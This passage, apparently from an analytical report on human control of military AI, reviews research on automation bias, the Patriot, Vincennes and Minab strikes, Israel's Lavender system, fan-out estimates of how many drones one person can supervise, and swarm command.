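A defender of the simple rule can accept all this and still prefer it. An inspector can check whether a weapon will fire without approval by reading its design and testing it. Whether an officer had "enough" time is a matter of opinion, so a government that wants to cheat can claim that the officer did. Crootof and colleagues concede part of the point when they explain that lawmakers like the rule because a human in the loop is a concrete, identifiable thing to regulate. The Michigan figures also suggest that even a poorly designed review can be better than none.

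DiNapoli answers that vague standards can work. Courts have long applied the "reasonable person" test to accidents, and the law of war already requires "all feasible" precautions. This argument is only partly convincing, because courts gave "reasonable person" a fairly clear meaning by deciding a great many cases, and few targeting decisions reach a court.

Some of the conditions for effective human control can be measured. A regulator can require a minimum time per decision, a maximum number of proposals per shift and a minimum catch rate for planted errors. Crootof and colleagues point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators already treat people and machines as a system, though they admit that the work is messy. Anyone with access to the records could check these numbers nearly as easily as the presence of a human.

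Access is the harder problem in defence. Armed forces mostly inspect themselves, and no government will get to see another's catch rates. This gives the simple rule of requiring human approval only a limited advantage, because a software setting can turn a required approval into a brief chance to veto, and outsiders would probably not see that either. Within one country's forces, it is sensible to keep the approval requirement where people want it and add the measurable conditions. The case for the simple rule is stronger in a treaty, because each extra condition would have to be negotiated and could not then be verified.

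## Whether supervisors notice when the machine is wrong

Studies in flight simulators, hospitals and, more recently, a military academy have tested how well people notice a machine's mistakes. Supervisors catch many errors, but people who would have got something right alone often get it wrong when a computer gives them wrong advice or fails to alert them.

### Three ways to miss an error

Supervisors miss errors partly because they get bored. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed signals, had volunteers watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. A drone supervisor watching an empty valley has much the same job. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues,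 people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Better targeting software makes fewer mistakes, so its supervisor may be more likely to miss the ones that remain.

People also follow wrong advice. If the drone's software labels a tractor as a launcher, the supervisor may accept the label without zooming in, even though the video would show the mistake. Psychologists call this an *error of commission*. In an *error of omission*, the supervisor misses a problem because the computer raised no alert. For example, if the software flags only vehicles, a supervisor who has come to rely on its flags may not look for children walking towards the launcher.

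Automation bias can lead supervisors to miss what the software overlooks or to follow its false alerts, and reducing one error can increase the other. Software that flags more objects will overlook fewer, but it will also produce more false alerts. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a computer's correct advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*.

### Students in a flight simulator

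Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint.

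Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
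| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Boredom alone cannot explain the gap, because both groups did the same tasks for the same length of time. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they could have caught the errors by glancing at the gauges or map.

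Even so, the aid improved the overall score because it was right so often. If the students had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid was wrong on about a fifth of events, though they might have trusted such an aid less.

The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain their errors either. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

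Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, but afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking operators whether they would check a warning is therefore much less reliable than observing them.

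### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to military work. It surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

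In most rounds, participants then received advice, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their first answer 23% of the time.

Participants' experience with AI affected how often they changed their answers. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But the figures include changes to correct answers as well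 as to wrong ones, so they measure reliance on advice more directly than bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) counts switches to a right answer separately from switches to a wrong one. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

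The result is encouraging for armed forces, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets also responded more to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which is what a commander would want.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases. Some of these people may have been confident in their first answer, but a unit whose operators reject that much good advice also loses accuracy.

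The task differs from real supervision in two ways that probably make the bias look smaller. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, while a targeting officer usually sees the software's suggestion first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while an army would only buy software that was more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The experiment also could not measure omissions, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

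### Doctors and AI advice

Researchers have run more experiments with recent AI in medicine than in defence. Doctors are a useful comparison because, like targeting officers, they have their own expertise and must decide how far to trust a recommendation.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone and then with a language model that cited its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

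The citations made both good and bad advice more persuasive. In 48 decisions, a doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so some of the supported wrong answers may have been more plausible. Still, a targeting officer could face the same problem when software attaches a real but irrelevant photograph to a wrong target.

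Experience helps supervisors notice errors less than one might expect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

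| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Bias appears much rarer in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That total includes assessments where the AI was right, so 7% understates how often experts gave in when the advice was wrong. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

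### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew thought they were the target. Their equipment also sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply.

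The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the accident summary Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004. This is longer than the 15 seconds usually given for vetoing a Patriot engagement, but it left little time to find other evidence. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about other air traffic. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

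On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The crew may have thought they were in the loop, with their approval needed to fire, but in automatic mode they were on the loop and could only intervene to stop it.

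Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, with an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings contributing. A Defense Science Board task force reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software, an approach that might suit a heavy missile attack but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles. A computer that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would still have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The crews therefore needed to be much more suspicious of the software than their training had made them.

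### The USS Vincennes in 1988

A crew had made the opposite mistake fifteen years earlier. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship.

Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but it did not label it an airliner on any screen. Sailors nevertheless reported that the aircraft was descending, and one associated it with a military code. The investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had probably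 played a large part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit.

In the Vincennes shooting and both Patriot shootings, the crew believed they were under attack and had minutes at most to check. An independent source could have shown them that they were wrong. A general instruction to trust the machine more or less would have prevented one kind of accident at the risk of causing the other, because operators don't know which situation they are in. The Vincennes is often cited in support of more trust, and the Patriot cases in support of less.

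### How long Israeli officers spent on Lavender's targets

Lavender is an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

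Israel's army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post report from December 2024, think early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They believe Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

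The 20-second figure rests on anonymous testimony that the army disputes. The army described what its rules required, while the officers described what some of them did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The army could settle much of the question by releasing records of when each recommendation arrived and when someone approved it, but it has not done so. If commanders did knowingly accept a 10% error rate, longer reviews by junior officers would not have changed that decision.

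### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab with two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Counts of the dead vary. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* puts the number of children killed at 123. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths in all and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

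The best account of what went wrong in the Minab school strike comes from officials who described an internal Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database.

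The AI involved was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and rank targets. The officials said that some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The software may well have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it was never built to perform.

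Other failures had little to do with AI. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many people worked in parallel and may have prepared targets in advance.

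Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people. A smaller staff has fewer people who might remember the 2019 observation or ask for a newer photograph.

Nothing published shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said humans kept the final authority over what to strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The public does not know what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen, how long they had, or whether they would have checked the site more carefully without Maven. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon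 had not published the investigation.

Witnesses at a September hearing had told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Minab case supports their point, although a slower process without AI might have relied on the same outdated entry.

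### Measures against automation bias

Teaching people about these errors is the measure with the clearest effect. Skitka tested it in a second experiment with 144 students, who flew four simulated flights with the same kind of aid, either alone or in pairs. Students with ordinary training followed 3.8 of the six wrong instructions on average. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.3. Students who also learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6, about a third fewer than the ordinary group.

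Two more obvious measures had no measurable effect on errors. In half the sessions, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction. Some students also worked with a co-pilot, and both were responsible for monitoring, though the co-pilot had arithmetic to do as well, just as real co-pilots have other duties. The co-pilot result weakens the case for rules that require two people to approve an attack, at least when both work from the same software output.

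None of the measures reduced omissions. The students missed an average of 1.9 of the six unannounced events, regardless of training, prompts or company.

Reminding people that they are responsible seems to have little effect. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a similar result in hiring. Stressing that users were responsible for the final choice did not help, but replacing a candidate's single overall score with ratings on several factors did. A targeting system could likewise show separate scores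 for the object's shape, its location and the age of the intelligence. An officer might then notice that a photograph was from 2016 and question it, whereas a combined confidence score of 92% would not show the photograph's age.

Explanations from the AI have a worse record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation helps only if the reader can check it against something else, and checking takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a computer more when its output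 is harder to verify.

Engineers can also reduce the number of errors that reach the supervisor. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The researchers studied how the AI's errors arose and adjusted the model so that it misled clinicians less often. Armed forces could do the same with targeting software, but only if they record which wrong suggestions their officers accept.

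After the Minab strike became public, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed, according to Hindustan Times. Such tools could have flagged the school, but they also give staff another reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to attack. A headquarters could test its officers by planting wrong proposals among the real ones, but this would measure only how often they follow bad advice. To measure omissions, it would also have to plant problems that the software does not flag, such as a ten-year-old record of a building that has since become a school, and see whether anyone asks for a new photograph.

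## How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor with several machines has less time for each one, including time to ask for a newer photograph. Armed forces still want fewer people per machine, because it often takes two or more people to operate a single drone. Published figures for how many drones one person can handle range from one to more than 150. Better software explains some of that range, but much of it comes from counting very different jobs as supervision.

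### The fan-out estimate

In 2003 the robotics researchers Olsen, Goodrich and Wood worked out a simple way to estimate *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can supervise at once, for robots on the ground. Fan-out depends on *neglect time* (NT), how long a machine can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and *interaction time* (IT), how long a person needs to bring its performance back up.

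Suppose the drone over the valley can search alone for 240 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 40 seconds to give it. While that drone is searching, the operator has time to spend 40 seconds on each of six others, which makes seven in all:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 240 / 40 + 1 = 7

When the operator finishes with the seventh drone, the first needs attention again.

The number of machines one person can supervise depends heavily on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone that only has to stay airborne and follow its search pattern may need no help for hours. But if a commander wants someone to check its video at least once a minute, its neglect time (how long it can be left unattended) falls to 60 seconds, and the same operator can manage only two drones.

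The estimate also assumes an ideal operator. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list its assumptions: drones need help one at a time, and the operator responds immediately and always turns to the drone that needs attention. None of these holds in practice. If the seven drones ran into trouble independently and at random, two or more would need help at the same moment about a quarter of the time, even with an instant response to each. Jamming or bad weather would make such overlaps more common by affecting several drones together.

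Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added *waiting time* (WT). A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Their formula adds both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting per interaction, the operator's capacity drops from seven drones to five, since 240 / (40 + 20) + 1 = 5. Interaction time already includes the time the operator spends working out a solution after turning to the drone.

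The formula is a rough correction because it counts the time a drone waits in a queue as time that occupies the operator, even though the drone needs no attention until its turn comes. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many drones a particular person could control.

### Drones that wait because nobody has noticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees. None had operated a real drone. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes to the plan and the other with 13. The participants were divided into four groups of three, and each group used software that gave a different amount of help.

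Most of the delay came from periods when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. Queues accounted for a fairly small part. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger area without redirecting it. Such lapses made up 63% of all delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, even with the operators' thinking time included in the total.

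Adding the delays cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest cut was for drones that armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. So even operators with very little to do overlooked drones that needed their attention.

Another group had software that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. These operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of their four drones and could not control them effectively. Each group had only three people, so the differences between the programs may be partly luck. But unnoticed problems were the largest source of delay overall, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects a supervisor to stop a bad attack, because the supervisor must first look at the right drone.

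### From one drone to twelve missiles

In an earlier experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that took no effort to fly. They redirected the missiles in flight to urgent new targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three separate measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they go from 10 or 11 aircraft to 17.

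The missile experiment also supported the rule of thumb that performance falls markedly once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. This is a second reason to prefer five drones to seven in the worked example. Seven drones would keep the operator busy every second, while five, each needing 40 seconds in a 300-second cycle, would keep the operator busy 67% of the time.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compared the missile result with other studies of one person controlling several vehicles. For each study, it took the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively and estimated how much of the work the computer had done. The computer kept the aircraft stable in every case.

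| Task in the study | Who handled the route | Who handled targets and sensors | Most machines controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no extra help | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Computer proposed, person approved | Person | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Person | Computer proposed, person approved | 2 |
| Combat drones, two research programmes | Mostly computer proposed, person approved | Computer proposed, person approved | 4 |
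| Drones attacking air defences | Computer proposed, person approved | Person chose from a few options or approved one | 5 |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Computer | Person approved or could veto | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Computer acted unless vetoed | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Computer | Computer proposed, person approved | 12 |

The numbers cluster at four or five and then jump to between eight and twelve. In the three studies with the highest numbers, the computer handled the route either alone or subject to a veto. The missile operators, who had the highest number in the table, still approved the choice of target. Their job was easier in one respect, because a missile's fast, one-way flight leaves little time for anything except choosing where it goes.

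These figures are less reliable than they look, because every study used a simulator and the levels of automation were assigned afterwards for the comparison. In most of the studies, "effectively controlled" meant that an expert observer had judged the performance good enough. One of the programmes with a limit of four had also tried six and eight combat drones. Its operators got used to accepting the computer's usually correct proposals, and with more automation they attacked more objects that were not targets. Counting only how many drones each person kept busy would not have revealed this problem.

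A later model used a stricter measure that combined fuel use, missed targets and the delays that operators caused. By this measure, one person did best with two to four combat drones, and performance got significantly worse beyond about five. One person can therefore keep more drones going than the number that gives the best results.

People also seem to be poor judges of their own limit. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) analysed a simulated search and rescue mission in which participants sent vehicles into a maze to collect objects. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still in the maze when time ran out. Participants scored best with four to six vehicles. Those given eight could have done as well as with six by leaving two parked, but the average participant sent more than six into the maze in the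 first minute. In the last minute they rushed to get vehicles out, often too late.

### Fifteen aircraft on a status board, three on video

Most of these participants were not professional drone operators. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of tests in Israel with people with years of military experience. The tests gave two very different answers depending on the job.

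In the first job, five operators only monitored the health of the aircraft, such as its engine and communications. Using numbers on a screen and a paper checklist, they took five minutes to check one aircraft and found monitoring five exhausting. The researchers then had the computer mark abnormal readings and show each aircraft's status as a single icon on a map. With these changes, the operators spotted most faults within about five seconds and could monitor roughly 15 aircraft. They felt they were losing control when the seventeenth arrived. When they also had to trace the cause of each fault, the limit fell to ten.

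The second job was to use the cameras. Ten operators followed a vehicle through a town, keeping a lock on it 42% of the time with two linked drones and 31% with one. With two drones, many set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close one. The researchers next gave each operator three drones and three tasks: guard a building, follow any suspicious vehicle that left it, and scan the shoreline. Seven of the ten operators gave up before the end.

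One operator could use three drones to watch a building if they had extra software, such as a tool that automatically moved a camera through a list of points. A fourth drone was too many, and some operators stopped looking at its video.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise either answer. But only the second job resembles the part of supervision that matters for a decision to attack, which is understanding what is on the ground. An operator can't get that understanding from 15 green icons, which only show that the engines are running.

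Porat and colleagues also compared single operators with teams. Three people with three drones missed 1% of the vehicles leaving the building, while one person with three drones and the extra software missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task, compared with three and a half. The groups were small, and the single operators had tools that the teams lacked, but the comparison suggests that adding people also has drawbacks.

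Dividing the work by skill may reduce those difficulties. *HELP* (2026) describes a laboratory system for training robots in which two people supervise twelve machines. One walks the floor, resets the robots and marks any that are going wrong. The other sits with a virtual-reality headset and takes over the marked robots by remote control. That is six robots per person, although neither person does the whole job for any robot.

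### Too much to do and too little

Overloaded operators let problems queue, rush their decisions and stop looking at some machines. Idle operators, like the volunteers who watched Mackworth's dial, may not be paying attention when something goes wrong. An organisation can therefore make supervision worse by giving an operator too few machines or too many.

In a computer simulation of an operator, Nehme and Cummings assumed that the operator would notice problems fastest when moderately busy and slowest when very busy or barely busy. They took the shape of this relationship from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which dates from a 1908 study of mice learning under electric shocks. The assumption is plausible, but it is too weak a basis for deciding exactly how busy an operator should be.

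These experiments provide stronger evidence that overload harms performance than that idleness does. When Porat and colleagues gave two people two drones, the pair described the mission as calm, even boring, but missed about as few vehicles as a single operator with the extra software, who found it challenging. The sessions may have been too short for boredom to affect performance much, whereas a real patrol can last all night.

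Other work also counts towards the 70% threshold. Each drone in the worked example needs 40 seconds out of every 280, or about 14% of the operator's time. If a fighter pilot spends half the time flying, navigating and watching for threats, only 20% is left for drones. That is enough for one such drone, well short of the three to eight that people around the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme have suggested. To control five within that 20%, the pilot could spend no more than 4% of the time on each, or about ten seconds every four minutes.

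### Mixed fleets and tasks that cannot wait

The simple formula requires identical machines. For a mixed fleet, a planner can add up the share of the operator's time that each machine takes. Nehme and Cummings simulated drones that needed 10 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds alone. Three of them would take 43% of the operator's time. Replacing one of the three with a surface boat that needs attention after 30 seconds raises the total to 54%. Replacing it instead with a drone that only relays radio signals, and can fly alone for 120 seconds, lowers the total to 36%. In the simulation, performance fell as the operator got busier, so using the boat reduced performance, while using the relay drone could improve it.

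The calculation leaves out the time people need to reorient themselves when they switch between kinds of machine or task. It also assumes that the operator checks no more often than necessary. An operator who looked in on each of three identical drones twice as often would go from 43% busy to 75%. Engineers tend to call this micromanagement, though someone worried about unnoticed errors might consider it diligent. A fleet planned around the minimum number of checks leaves no time for extra ones.

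Researchers still use fan-out to choose fleet sizes. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for controlling inspection drones, measured how long pilots took for each kind of intervention. Relaunching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds, taking manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS took 38, and planning a new path took 51. Each drone needed an intervention about every 263 seconds, and half of these were simple take-offs. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve drones, or about seven or eight if the pilot is to be busy less than 70% of the time.

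A supervisor's average workload can hide dangerous peaks in demand. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects such as test tubes would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It warns, however, that these averages do not limit how many robots might call for help at once or how long they would wait. It proposes pausing any robot that is waiting.

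Pausing works well when a machine can stop safely. A robot arm can, and a driverless car usually can, which helps the company running it manage with fewer staff. A drone can circle while its fuel lasts, but the launcher it has found may drive away in the meantime. A missile cannot pause. For tasks that cannot wait, a planner has to consider the worst few minutes of a mission, when several machines need decisions before a deadline. Fan-out does not measure the supervisor's workload in those minutes.

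### Commanding a swarm as one unit

An operator can also give one order to a whole group and let the machines divide up the work. Suppose the operator commands groups of 20 drones, and each group needs 40 seconds of attention after every 240 seconds of working on its own. The operator can still handle seven groups, but that now means 140 drones. Looking at every drone once per 280-second cycle would allow only two seconds for each.

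The US research agency DARPA tested this kind of command in its OFFSET programme, which aimed to give small infantry units large swarms of air and ground robots for use in cities. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes one method from an early field experiment. The user marks areas of interest on a tablet but does not direct individual robots. Each robot communicates with the others and keeps adjusting its own path so that together they spend most of their time in the marked areas. The researchers expected this method to free people for other work but had not yet tested how much mental effort it took.

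The trials grew over four years at five urban training ranges. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by one of the teams that built the swarms, describes its largest experiment as a test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. Raytheon BBN, which led another team, said one person had controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones.

In *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?* (2023), Julie Adams and colleagues used body sensors and questionnaires to study the person in charge of that second swarm. The commander completed the missions, often in difficult conditions, and the researchers concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm. But the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold. The commander was also a specialist who knew the system well, and a newly trained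 soldier might not do the same.

One person can send out 100 robots, give them useful tasks and redirect them. Nobody has shown that one person can also know what each of them is looking at, or notice when one makes a mistake, and the camera experiments suggest that the limit for that is about three. A report that an operator "controlled" a swarm normally means only that the operator sent out, tasked and redirected the robots.

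Swarms in combat have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with one scouting drone and two that dropped small bombs. People set the target area, and the drones determined among themselves when to strike. Each operation took three people instead of the previous nine, which is still one person per drone.

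Group command does not remove the limit if a person has to approve every attack. The operator's workload then depends on how many targets the swarm finds, and the swarm's size matters only because a bigger swarm may find more. An operator who is busy no more than 70% of the time can approve about 63 targets an hour if each approval takes 40 seconds, but only about four if each takes ten minutes, as a proper check does in the earlier headquarters example.

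A commander who wants more attacks than that must add people or let one decision cover several targets. If that decision covers any launcher the swarm finds, rather than one particular group of vehicles, the swarm counts as an autonomous weapon system under the US directive, even if its operator watches all 140 drones on a screen.

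## What automating low-level tasks leaves for people

Automation has spread unevenly across the routine work of running a machine, and people still do the tasks it has not reached. One operator can command a swarm only because computers keep each drone stable and on course, but people still charge the batteries, fit the explosives and mend cracked propellers. On a Reaper patrol, mechanics far outnumber the pilots and sensor operators.

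### Why some tasks automate well

A task is easier to automate when the computer can measure success, the setting is predictable, feedback comes quickly and errors do little harm. Computers have long kept drones level, a task that has all four features.

| Task | Measure of success | Setting | Feedback | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising the aircraft | Difference from the intended attitude | Mostly predictable | Under a second | Tiny, if the next correction fixes it |
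| Following a route | Distance from the planned line | Predictable in good weather | Seconds | Usually small |
| Landing on a prepared runway | Position and speed relative to the runway | Surveyed in advance, but the wind varies | Under a second | Small until the last moments, then high |
| Recognising an unusual object | None, unless someone knows the right answer | Open-ended | Hours later, or never | Possibly the wrong people's deaths |
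| Flying a damaged aircraft | The same as for normal flight | Different each time | Under a second, but hard to interpret | Loss of the aircraft |
| Rearming | Whether the missile has locked into place | Varies with weather, wear and parking position | Seconds | A damaged missile or an injured crew |

Landing can be automated even though a crash is expensive, because the computer can correct the many small errors that occur during an approach, and can abandon a bad approach and try again. For the US Army's Shadow, a small surveillance drone, a radar beside the runway tracks a transponder on the aircraft. A computer compares the drone's position with the planned descent and sends corrections until the drone touches down.

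Damage makes the setting unpredictable because the aircraft no longer responds to its controls in the way its software was designed to handle. Unusual objects are difficult because a drone that mislabels one, such as a tractor as a launcher, receives no signal that it was wrong and so cannot correct the error.

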